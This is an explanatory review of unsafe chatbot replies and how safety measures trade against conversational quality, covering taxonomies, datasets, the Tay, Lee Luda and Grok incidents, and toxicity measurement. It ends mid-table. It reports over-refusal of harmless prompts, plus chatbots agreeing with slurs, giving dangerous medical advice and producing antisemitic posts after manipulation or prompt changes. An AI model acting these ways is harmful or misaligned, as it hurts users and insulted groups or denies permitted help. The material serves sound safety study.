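# Unsafe replies in single-turn dialogue and the cost of preventing them in conversational quality

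## What is single-turn dialogue, and what makes a reply unsafe?

A dialogue model is a program that reads a message in ordinary language and writes a reply. ChatGPT and Claude are dialogue models, and so were the simpler chatbots before them. Nearly all current ones use a language model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To answer a message, the program feeds the conversation to the network, which continues the text piece by piece until the reply is complete.

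A turn is one message by one speaker. The context is everything the model reads before it replies: the user's latest message, any earlier messages, and often a "system prompt", a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the service. In single-turn dialogue, the user sends one message and the model sends one reply, with no earlier messages. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) instead counts an exchange between two speakers as one turn, so two of its turns can contain four messages.

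Even in a single exchange, a model's reply may insult the user, agree with a slur or recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. Developers can prevent such replies in several ways, but some of these also make the model evasive, incoherent or dull.

### Three settings

Researchers test the safety of replies in three settings that are easy to confuse. In a single-turn test, the model gets one message with no history, and a person or a program judges its reply. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) describes such a test on two chatbots. The researchers took messages from existing datasets, collected a reply to each, and sorted the pairs by whether the message, the reply, both or neither was toxic.

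Other tests also score a single reply but place it at the end of a longer conversation. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) kept 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They gave every model these same conversations, and three people judged the safety of each reply that came next. This makes the comparison fair, but because the earlier messages are fixed, nobody can adjust the attack to the model being tested.

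The remaining setting covers a whole conversation, in which the user reacts to what the model has just written and one bad reply can lead to another. To collect their data, Xu and colleagues paid online workers to chat with a bot for fourteen messages, provoke it, and mark every unsafe reply. The bot's score was the number of replies marked unsafe.

AI companies now publish safety results for both single messages and whole conversations. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model) reports that 99.28% of the model's replies were harmless when single messages suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. In the multi-turn test on the same subject, another model plays the user, and a conversation passes only if Claude behaves appropriately throughout. Claude passed 69% of the time, give or take nine points. Both tests were run without a system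 prompt. One could not have predicted the multi-turn result from the single-turn one, but the tests use different prompts and marking criteria, so the thirty-point gap does not measure the effect of length alone.

### Toxic replies and unsafe replies

A toxic reply is insulting, hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive, or endorses such language. Many studies take their definition from Perspective API, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) follows it in describing a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. An unsafe reply is one that is toxic or harmful in some other way, such as a polite reply that gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

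Whether a reply is unsafe is a matter of judgement. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, call safety ill-defined because what people accept varies by culture and person and changes over time. Individual judges also disagree. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, showed each comment in their data to five workers and counted it as offensive if at least two thought so. Requiring more workers to agree could only have reduced the number of comments counted as offensive.

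Dinan and colleagues sort the failures into three types, which later work has largely kept.

The simplest case is the instigator effect, in which the model itself produces the harmful content. For example, a user mentions having just moved to a small town, and the model replies that only failures end up there. Dinan and colleagues also call this the Tay effect, after a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 because of its offensive output.

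In the yea-sayer effect, the user supplies the harmful content and the model goes along with it. For example, a user writes that people from the next village are too lazy to hold a job, and the model answers, "So true." The label also covers other unsatisfactory answers to such a message. It is also called the ELIZA effect, after an early program that reflected users' own phrases back to them without understanding them.

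The impostor effect occurs when a model gives bad advice in a high-stakes situation as though it were qualified to do so. For example, a user asks whether they can drive after a double dose of cold medicine, and the model says yes because the drowsiness wears off quickly. Dinan and colleagues have in mind medical questions, emergencies and talk of self-harm.

The types overlap. A model that agrees with a user's despairing remark about self-harm is a yea-sayer, but it may also be giving dangerous advice. The division is still useful because the remedies differ. Dinan and colleagues argue that cleaner training data may reduce the instigator effect, but that a model can avoid the other two only if it recognises what kind of situation it is in. They point to a 2018 experiment by Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser, in which a model trained on filtered data produced less offensive text of its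 own but still responded badly to abuse from users.

### Why "I agree" can be unsafe

A yea-sayer, a model that agrees with harmful messages, is hard to catch with any test that looks only at the reply. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) builds its taxonomy around this problem. It separates utterance-level unsafety, which is visible in the sentence itself, from context-sensitive unsafety, where an innocent sentence becomes harmful because of the message it answers. For example, "I think so" means almost nothing by itself, but it is a racist statement when it answers a message that calls all members of a race violent.

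They divide the context-sensitive cases into six categories. Replies in the first three categories in the table harm the user, and those in the last three mainly harm other people. The examples are invented and mild.

| Category | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offending User | Insults the user indirectly, for instance by returning an insult | "And you aren't?" after "You are a nuisance" |
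| Risk Ignorance | Overlooks a danger to the user's mental or physical health | "Sounds restful" after "I haven't left my bed for two weeks" |
| Unauthorized Expertise | Gives professional advice, above all medical, without the qualification | "Just stop taking them" after "My tablets make me dizzy" |
| Toxicity Agreement | Endorses abuse or violence in the message | "He had it coming" after "I'm glad somebody hit him" |
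| Biased Opinion | Expresses a prejudice about a social group | "Good luck to the other drivers" after "My sister bought a car" |
| Sensitive Topic Continuation | Takes a side on a contested subject | "I'd never vote for him" after "What do you think of the mayor?" |

DiaSafety, the taxonomy's dataset, holds about 11,000 pairs of one message and one reply. It leaves out the sixth category, which Sun and colleagues considered too subjective to label. Human judges first read each reply alone, and the researchers discarded any that looked unsafe by itself. The remaining unsafe replies are therefore unsafe only in light of the message before them.

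Sun and colleagues then trained a safety classifier, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, once with the preceding message and once without. They measured it by F1, a score out of 100 that rises as a classifier catches more unsafe replies and falls as it raises more false alarms. The classifier scored 84.0 with the preceding message and 70.6 without it. The drop was largest for Offending User (85.2 to 63.0) and small for Unauthorized Expertise (94.5 to 90.9), presumably because medical words in the reply are enough to identify it. Perspective API, given only the reply, labelled nearly everything safe and scored 40.8, below the 50.8 expected from random labels.

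Sun and colleagues had already removed the replies that such a tool catches, so that last figure does not measure how often the tool fails in ordinary use. The result still matters for studies that score message and reply separately. *Why So Toxic?* used Perspective API to sort exchanges into four groups, and a bare "I agree" after a slur would probably count there as a harmless reply to a toxic message.

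### How a model comes to produce such replies

Chatbots from around 2020 learned to converse mostly from internet forums. The main model of Xu and colleagues, a version of Facebook's BlenderBot, was first trained on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit. Such training makes a model more likely to produce the replies people actually wrote, including insults. When Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier on human replies on Reddit, it flagged 16.5% of them. It flagged 19.3% of the replies that a model trained only on Reddit gave to Reddit conversations. Further training on politer dialogues written by paid workers lowered this to 10.0%.

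The context also matters, because a network that continues text tends to continue it in the same tone. After Reddit conversations, 10.0% of the politer BlenderBot's replies were flagged, compared with only 1.8% after conversations from the paid workers.

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, report a much steeper contrast for newer networks. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that has not been trained as an assistant, they give a "toxicity probability" of 98.75% after toxic prompts and 20.33% after harmless ones. The direction of this difference is believable, but the levels are less so. The model was completing half-sentences rather than replying to a partner. The paper also defines its measure as an average toxicity score, which cannot be correct as stated, because an average of 98.75% would exceed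 the maximum of 0.84 reported for the same model and prompts.

A reply can also be unsafe because it agrees with an offensive comment. ("Agree" describes the wording of the reply; the model need not hold any view.) Baheti and colleagues collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half of them chosen because a classifier had marked the last comment as offensive, and had workers label whether each reply agreed with the comments before it. People agreed with 42% of offensive comments and only 13% of safe ones. The researchers guess that most readers who dislike an offensive comment don't reply, so the replies come from those who approve, and the training data contain no trace of the readers who stayed silent. DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

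Of the three chatbots that Sun and colleagues compared, BlenderBot had the lowest share of unsafe replies in every category except Toxicity Agreement. They suspect that training it to express empathy made it more likely to agree with toxic messages.

Removing unsafe examples from the training data only partly prevents unsafe replies. DialoGPT's developers filtered out threads with offensive phrases, which made profanity rare. Baheti and colleagues found it in 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies, compared with 39.59% of GPT-3's. But 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies were still offensive, mostly without profanity. Xu and colleagues add that a model trained without examples of abuse doesn't learn how to respond to it. Because their models often copied the input, such a model may repeat a user's abuse.

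Evaluation did not correct any of this. Dinan and colleagues observe that developers usually judged their chatbots by how human or engaging they seemed, and that none of the usual methods accounted for harm.

### Coherence and engagingness

Those older standards still matter because safety measures can damage them. Coherence is how well a reply makes sense and follows from the message it answers. If a user writes that her dog is ill and the model replies that it prefers trains, the reply is grammatical but incoherent. Early chatbots made this kind of mistake quite often. Workers in the Reddit study judged about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies, and an eighth of GPT-3's, implausible in their context. The workers also agreed less about whether chatbot replies were offensive than about whether human replies were. The researchers thought this was probably because so many of the chatbots' replies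 made little sense.

Engagingness is how much a person wants to keep talking to the model. Xu and colleagues asked judges to choose between two chatbots with the question "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" A reply can be coherent without being engaging. "That's a shame" is a coherent reply to the news about the dog, but people would soon tire of a partner who said nothing else.

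Xu and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between safety and quality with a model that always replies that it does not know how to respond, which offends nobody but is far from engaging. Meade and colleagues make the same point about a system that constantly apologises. Neither example proves that making a model safer must make its conversation worse. Xu and colleagues thought a chatbot could be both highly engaging and inoffensive, and set out to test whether they could build one.

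### From imitation to preference training

Until about 2022, most of this research studied chatbots built for small talk and trained to imitate human text. Today's assistants also start by learning to predict human text, but they then go through preference training, in which human or AI judges compare replies and the model shifts towards the ones they prefer. In 2023, Meade and colleagues described the version with human judges, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as one of two widely adopted ways to address unsafe replies, along with filters that block them.

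Training that goes beyond imitating text has made models less prone to unsafe replies. Zhang and colleagues tested a base Llama model and a version further trained to follow instructions. After toxic prompts, the base version scored 98.75% and the instruction-tuned version 62.79%. The instruction-tuned version scored 2.58% after harmless prompts. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) studied five language models in English and several languages of Singapore, and found that most gave relatively few hateful replies to toxic messages, with the fewest in English. Adding two examples to the start of the prompt moderately raised the rates for Mistral and Llama 3.1, so context still affects how these models reply.

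The purpose of the conversation has also changed. A small-talk chatbot only had to keep a person interested, but people often bring requests to an assistant, and an overcautious model can refuse harmless ones. In its system card, Anthropic therefore reports both how often the model answers a risky single-turn message harmlessly and how often it refuses a benign one.

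## Why do toxic replies matter?

A toxic reply can harm other people as well as the user who receives it. It may insult a group the user does not belong to, reach other readers if it appears in public, or encourage a user who is already hostile to someone. Researchers have rarely measured these harms directly, and much of the evidence comes from public cases in which a company had to switch off a chatbot.

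### Tay, Lee Luda and Grok

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds, on Twitter in March 2016. Tay soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. According to the BBC's *Tay*, the company's head of research apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. He did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay repeated the phrase and learned it for later use. If that is right, one message was enough to make Tay repeat a slur, but its later replies to other people depended on what earlier users had taught it.

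Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, seems to have needed less provocation. Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, based it on about 100 billion messages between couples on the messaging service KakaoTalk and released it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. Lee (2021) reports in *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* that it attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. When a user asked for its opinion of lesbians, Luda replied, "I hate them, they are creepy." That single question was probably enough to produce the reply, although the reports do not rule out earlier conversation. Other users described online how they had trained Luda to talk about sex, which took repeated interaction. Scatter Lab filtered certain keywords, but the reply about lesbians contains no word that such a filter would obviously catch.

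Scatter Lab announced the suspension of the service on 12 January 2021. Civic groups petitioned South Korea's human rights watchdog over Luda's remarks about women and minorities, according to a press report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 106*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* explains that in April the privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for eight violations of data protection law. The hateful replies brought the company to the regulator's attention, but the fine doesn't measure how much harm they did. Users also brought a class action over their data. A Seoul court ruled in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

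Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people who tag it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes an exchange in which a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. When asked why, it described the persecution of the Jews with approval. Each reply followed a single question, but the exchange came after inflammatory posts from a troll account, and xAI had recently changed Grok's instructions.

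Accounts differ on which change mattered. Czopek points to a line that xAI added to the system prompt over the previous weekend, which told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI blamed an update made on the night of 7 July, which restored outdated instructions for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the instructions that xAI identified by experiment as the cause. They told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

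This is xAI's own explanation, but it is plausible because language models tend to continue in the tone of their context. It is also relevant to the trade-off between safety and conversational quality, since one of the instructions xAI blamed was meant to make Grok a better conversation partner.

xAI paused Grok's replies, removed posts and apologised. On 9 July a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting the founder of the Turkish republic, the president and religious values, as Global Voices reported in *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Poland's digitisation minister wanted the European Commission to investigate after Grok insulted Polish politicians, among them the prime minister, according to Quartz's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok is under fire after insulting Polish politicians*.

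Two months earlier, a changed instruction alone had been enough to produce toxic replies. Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, although the users had not raised the subject. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt.

Similar reports continued in 2026. *Elon Musk's X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot* (Business Standard, 2026), a Reuters story from 8 March, cited a Sky News report that X was investigating racist posts Grok had written in response to user prompts. Reuters could not immediately verify the Sky News video. In August, IBTimes UK reported that users had made Grok post offensive messages by exploiting a loophole involving their profile descriptions. If Grok read the profile text along with the user's post, a check on the post alone would have missed the attack. The brief reports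 don't establish whether a single message was enough to elicit the offensive posts in either case.

### What is known about each kind of harm

The most obvious harm to the user is a direct insult. Baheti and colleagues studied chatbot replies to Reddit threads and found that the offensive ones attacked individuals more often than demographic groups. This finding does not show how much the insults hurt people. The worst case is a reply that pushes a vulnerable person towards suicide. Baheti and colleagues mention that GPT-3 recommended suicide to a hypothetical patient. That example had no actual victim, but it makes the danger real enough to plan for.

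The evidence that insulted groups object is firmer. Korean civic groups complained about Luda, and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, complained about Grok. These complaints are good evidence of offence but weak evidence of anything further, such as more discrimination against those groups. A member of the insulted group may also be the person talking to the chatbot. For example, a lesbian teenager who asked Luda the question above would have been insulted in a conversation she had started for fun.

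The number of third parties who see a toxic reply depends mostly on where it appears. Tay and Grok posted in public, and even Luda's private replies spread as screenshots. In *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, Burke (2025) reports the Anti-Defamation League's warning that Grok's posts would "amplify and encourage" antisemitism already surging on X. This is an advocacy group's prediction rather than a measurement. To test it, researchers would have to compare what people posted before and after seeing Grok's replies, ideally with a control group of similar people who had not seen them.

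Chatbots may also confirm the views of hostile users. Here researchers have at least measured how often a chatbot agrees.

### Agreement with hostile users

The main early evidence comes from ToxiChat, a dataset of Reddit threads. Baheti and colleagues used it to show that DialoGPT and GPT-3 were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. The threads averaged about three comments, so most of the models' replies followed a short conversation rather than a single message.

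In a second evaluation, two annotators judged replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. DialoGPT agreed with the comment in 21.2% of cases and disagreed in 7.2%. BlenderBot, which had further training on polite and empathetic dialogue, both agreed (26.0%) and disagreed (14.4%) more often. Many of its agreeing replies opened with a phrase like "I know right?"

Baheti and colleagues assumed that agreeing with an offensive remark makes a speaker offensive too. In ToxiChat, workers marked 90.7% of the human replies that agreed with an offensive comment as offensive. The assumption held less well for BlenderBot. The annotators found only 13.6% of its replies offensive, so at most about half of the replies that agreed with an offensive comment could have been offensive. For instance, after an obscene attack on a basketball player, BlenderBot said that it didn't like him either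 because he flopped too much, which is agreement but hardly abuse. Agreement rates therefore overstate the number of toxic replies, though they do show how often a hostile user would have found support.

ToxiChat cannot show how such support affects the user, because the models answered archived threads and the original commenters never saw the replies. The models are also long out of date.

In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations with more recent assistants (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude) that users had chosen to share publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. For each conversation, they calculated one average toxicity score for the user's messages and another for the model's replies. The rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.45 and 0.66, depending on the platform and the toxicity detector. A correlation of 0 would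 mean the scores were unrelated, and 1 would mean they put the conversations in exactly the same order.

Yan and colleagues conclude that more toxic users elicit more toxic replies. That is likely, but the correlation could also have other causes. If a user asks for a translation of an insult, both the request and an accurate answer may score as toxic. A rude reply may also provoke the user to be rude in return. Whatever the cause, the average toxicity of replies across all users is a poor measure of what the most hostile users receive.

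### Why developers must expect hostile messages

People were rude to chatbots long before chatbots worked well. *Rude awakening for art of artificial intelligence* (Tysome, 2006) reports that the researcher Antonella De Angeli found users frequently insulting and flirting with chatbots, and that 11% of the conversations she monitored with one called Jabberwacky were pornographic. *A comparison between human–human online conversations and human–chatbot conversations* (Hill, Ford and Farreras, 2015) found far more profanity in messages to a chatbot than in messages between people. A developer who uses conversations between people to estimate how much abuse a chatbot will receive will therefore probably estimate too low.

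Some of this rudeness may not carry over to today's assistants, which people use for work as well as amusement. In the shared conversations, one detector flagged 4.1% of user messages as toxic and another flagged 2.9%. Yan and colleagues compare the lower figure with two older collections. The same kind of check flagged 3.08% of user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains conversations from a website for trying out and comparing models, and 6.05% in WildChat, whose users got free access in exchange for their chat logs. The lower rate does not show that users have become politer, because people may well leave their nastiest conversations out of what they share.

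Even at 3%, hostile messages are part of normal use, and not all of their senders are deliberate attackers. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots hold 553 conversations with people who post toxic comments online. They read 150 of these closely and found six themes, including trolling, frustration, users' justifications of their own behaviour, and openness to change. One participant defended a comment by calling the person he had answered stupid and naming that person's nationality. The chatbot suggested providing evidence and asking questions, and he seemed to take this well. So a model can keep such a conversation going without agreeing with the insult, though some participants found the bots condescending or annoying.

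*Why So Toxic?* found that harmless questions, as well as hostile messages, could draw toxic replies.

### The case for tolerating some offence

A company that wanted to remove every offensive reply would first have to decide which replies are offensive, and people disagree about that. In ToxiChat, two workers who judged the same comment gave it the same label 82.8% of the time, but most comments are inoffensive, so two people would often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was only 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Friends insult each other affectionately, and a joke about death may comfort someone who works in a hospital. A rule strict enough to satisfy the most easily offended judge would forbid many replies that other people enjoy.

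Some adults also want crude, sexual or dark conversation. A chatbot that writes a filthy limerick for a man who asked for one seems to harm no one. People also don't expect each other never to cause offence. When Baheti and colleagues ran a classifier on replies to offensive Reddit threads, it marked 29.8% of the human replies as offensive and 29.6% of DialoGPT's. Many users might reasonably accept an occasional tasteless reply from a livelier chatbot, especially as filters also block harmless talk.

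This argument is strong for a private conversation with an adult who has asked for that kind of talk, but much weaker when the replies harm someone else. The Jewish users of X had not agreed to see Grok's posts, and most of Luda's users were teenagers. Context can also make an innocent phrase offensive as easily as it can excuse a rude one.

Better conversation probably doesn't require more offensive replies, either. In the test on 250 offensive threads, annotators judged 91.2% of BlenderBot's replies plausible, compared with 65.2% of DialoGPT's, yet BlenderBot was offensive about half as often (13.6% against 26.0%). This shows that a model can be better on both measures. Baheti and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot's replies were more plausible because it was a larger model, so the comparison doesn't show that safety improves conversation.

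### A small rate at a large scale

Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, flagged 1.6% of replies in the shared conversations, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2%. At these rates, Detoxify would flag 16,000 of every million replies, and OpenAI's tool would flag 32,000.

Most of the flagged replies may be harmless. Yan and colleagues counted a reply as toxic when Detoxify scored it above 0.1 out of 1, a low threshold, and Detoxify and OpenAI's tool often disagreed. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies and OpenAI's tool flagged 3.1%, although there were only 946 Claude conversations. For Grok, Detoxify flagged 3.7% and OpenAI's tool 6.3%. Replies are also about eight times as long as user messages on average, so they contain more text that a detector could flag. People choose which conversations to share, so the rate in private use could be higher or lower.

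Suppose, then, that only one flagged reply in a hundred is really toxic. This share is an assumption chosen to be cautious, not a measurement. A million replies would then contain 160 to 320 toxic ones. Yan and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 700 million people a week by mid-2025. If each of them received just one reply a week, the total would be

700 million × 0.00016 = 112,000 toxic replies a week,

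or 224,000 at the higher rate.

For an individual user the same rate looks quite different. Someone who receives 1,000 replies in a year would have a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.00016)^1000 ≈ 15%

of seeing even one toxic reply, if such replies were spread evenly. They probably aren't. Given the correlation between users' toxicity and the model's, a polite user's chance should be lower and a hostile user's higher. This helps to explain why the bargain can look good to most users while the company still has many thousands of toxic replies to answer for.

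The benefits of a livelier chatbot grow with scale, as do its toxic replies. If a thousand pleasant conversations are worth one tasteless remark, then a billion are worth a million such remarks. But this treats every toxic reply as equally bad. A reply that urges suicide may be so rare that a small service never produces one, while a service with hundreds of millions of users could produce many. The calculation for the individual user also assumed that errors are independent, which may not be true at this scale. A faulty instruction in a system prompt can affect every conversation at once, as Grok's did for 16 hours.

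## How are the safety and the quality of a reply measured?

How safe a chatbot appears depends on the measure used. Meade and colleagues had OPT-6.7B, an open language model from Meta, answer about 1,000 messages from DiaSafety and scored the same replies in three ways. The share rated safe was 87% with a list of offensive words, 74% with Perspective API, and 58% with a classifier that also used the user's message. Measures of quality can disagree just as much. Any claim that a method makes a chatbot safer without making its conversation worse therefore depends on which measures of safety and quality are chosen.

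### Word lists and classifiers

The crudest way to measure safety is to search each reply for words on a list. This takes little computation and gives the same result every time. It raises a false alarm when a listed word has an innocent use, as "breast" does in a reply about cancer screening, and it misses insults made of ordinary words. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a word list flagged 0.1% of DialoGPT's replies to Reddit conversations, while a trained classifier flagged 21.4%. When the researchers stopped BlenderBot from using any listed word, its word-list score necessarily fell from 1.7% to zero, but the classifier still flagged 9.1% of its replies, compared with 10.0% before.

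A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it can recognise an insult that contains no swear word. It gives each message a probability of being unsafe, and the researcher chooses the threshold above which a message counts as unsafe. Some classifiers read only the reply, while others also read the conversation before it and did much better on Sun and colleagues' context-dependent examples.

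Reading the earlier messages helped less on conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. One of Xu and colleagues' classifiers, trained mainly on single comments, scored 84.8 on Wikipedia comments but only 60.7 on the provoked conversations. Adding single messages from such conversations to its training data raised the second score to 78.3, and letting the classifier also read the earlier messages raised that score to 80.8. The kind of training example therefore mattered more here than the context did, and a classifier's score on web comments is a poor guide to how well it will judge a chatbot.

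### Perspective API

Perspective API, built by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It was free and fast, and it became the standard tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw will run the service until 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat a measurement made with it.

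Such measurements were already hard to compare over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues describe how other researchers rescored the same text in RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in a well-known toxicity ranking.

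The score is also easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised it on a sample in which half the texts were toxic, whereas in ordinary use far fewer are. Suppose that a score of 0.7 really did mean a 70% chance of toxicity in the balanced sample. The odds there are 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33. If only 2% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, and they otherwise resemble the toxic texts in the sample, the odds become

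2.33 × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.048,

which is a probability of about 4.5%. More than nine in ten replies with that score would be harmless.

Perspective scores each text without its context, so it can misjudge replies that reject a prejudice, since they usually have to name it. When a user wrote that the Chinese would cheat at anything, the reply from one of Meade and colleagues' systems included "The Chinese are not all cheaters." Taken alone, that reply puts a nationality next to an accusation. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues cite later work in which Perspective labelled replies to hate speech as hateful themselves.

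Meade and colleagues suspect that this explains a reversal in their results. The classifier that used the context rated the system just quoted safer than a model fine-tuned on safe replies (77.6% safe against 74.2%), but Perspective rated the fine-tuned model safer (94.5% against 89.3%). The explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require reading the flagged replies and counting how many argue against a prejudice. If the explanation is right, tuning a chatbot to Perspective's scores will tend to make it change the subject when it could have disagreed.

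The obvious replacements have some of the same faults. Detoxify, the classifier behind some of the ShareChat figures, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation tool without changing the tool's name. With Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, the researcher writes the definition of unsafe content into the prompt. This allows for more context, but two studies that report Llama Guard scores may have used different definitions.

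### Human raters and model judges

People can recognise irony, a quoted slur or a dangerous omission, but a yes-or-no label doesn't show how much they disagree. The workers who provoked Xu and colleagues' chatbots also guessed, for each reply they marked as unsafe, how many people would agree: almost nobody, fewer than 10%, fewer than half, or more than half. This records some of the uncertainty, although each answer is only one worker's guess. The choice of raters also matters because standards differ between cultures, and Meade and colleagues warn that all of theirs were North American. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so studies that rely on them tend to be small.

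A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that gets the message, the reply and written instructions, and returns a label or a score. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) used Alibaba's Qwen-max to score replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). A judge is much cheaper than hiring people and can take the context into account.

The choice of judge can change the result. In their test for over-refusal, they gave Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, the harmless but sensitive prompts of the XSTest benchmark, and counted refusals both with a model judge and by searching for stock phrases. With a defence called SafeDecoding, the model refused 65.6% of the prompts according to the phrase search but 28.4% according to the judge. Presumably many replies contained a stock phrase but still answered the question. With a different defence, the model refused far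 fewer prompts than with SafeDecoding according to the phrase search (49.2%), but slightly more according to the judge (29.6%). The judge's figures are more believable because a phrase search does not distinguish cautions from refusals, but checking their accuracy would require human labels. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses a model judge for toxicity publish its settings and instructions.

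### Scoring quality without human raters

Several quality measures compare the model with what a person actually wrote. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a human reply. If the reply has N word pieces, and the model gave the i-th piece the probability p_i, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i ).

A model that gave every piece a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely pieces each time. Lower perplexity is better. But perplexity doesn't measure the replies the model itself produces, so a safety filter could replace half of them with an apology without changing the model's perplexity.

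The F1 score for word overlap does look at the model's own reply. It uses the same formula as the F1 score for classifiers but applies it to words. Precision P is the share of the model's words that also occur in the human reply, recall R is the share of the human's words that occur in the model's reply, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a user writes that her dog is ill, and the human reply used for comparison is "Oh no, is he eating?" The reply "Oh no, is he singing?" shares four of its five words, so P, R and F1 are all 0.8. "Poor thing. What did your vet say?" shares none and scores 0, although it is a much better reply. Such errors partly average out over thousands of replies. In Xu and colleagues' tests, BlenderBot had an F1 of 0.182 and DialoGPT 0.114, and human raters also found BlenderBot more engaging. This agreement is some reason to trust F1 for comparing two very different models,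 but less reason to trust it for measuring the effect of a small change to one model.

DEB, a trained scorer from 2020, needs no human reply for comparison. It predicts whether a reply follows from the message before it, and Meade and colleagues report the percentage of replies that pass. DEB therefore measures coherence, a minimal requirement for good conversation that an unsafe reply can also meet, such as "So true" in response to a slur. Of OPT-6.7B's replies to DiaSafety, 88% passed DEB, but the context classifier rated only 58% as safe.

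Model judges can assess quality more broadly. Leong and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Prompt Chaining to Improve Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, used UniEval to score coherence, engagingness and naturalness separately. Meade and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 choose the reply that was more "helpful," "relevant," "detailed," and "respectful". That question is poorly suited to studying trade-offs because a safer reply will usually be more respectful, so it scores higher on quality just for being safer. The word "detailed" also encourages the judge to prefer the longer reply. Meade and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this measure alone, and they also asked people about engagingness and coherence in separate questions.

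### Which chatbot would people rather talk to?

Engagingness is usually measured by asking people to choose between two chatbots. In the procedure introduced by *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019), a rater reads a whole conversation with each chatbot and picks one of the two. *ACUTE-EVAL* tested different wordings of each question and kept those that worked best, including the question about a long conversation that Xu and colleagues use. The result is a win rate, where 50% means that raters had no overall preference. A direct choice avoids the problem that one rater may give four out of five where another would give three. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) also used a cheaper version, in which raters read conversations that each chatbot had with itself. Because no human takes part in these conversations, they cannot show how the chatbot treats a difficult partner.

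The conclusions of studies of safety measures often depend on the win rate's margin of error, because the hoped-for result is no loss of quality. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin is about 98/√n percentage points for n independent judgements. With 100 judgements it is almost ten points either way, so a method that lowered the true win rate to 42% could easily pass as "not significantly different". With 400 judgements the margin is about five points.

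Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested how much the evaluation method affects the results. Paid workers chatted with BlenderBot and three related models, with six messages on each side. Some workers chose between two possible replies at every step, others rated a single chatbot after each reply and again at the end, and others compared two finished conversations. The table gives BlenderBot's win rate on preference against each of the other models.

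| How the other model differs | Choice between replies | Choice between conversations | Rating of each reply | Rating of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
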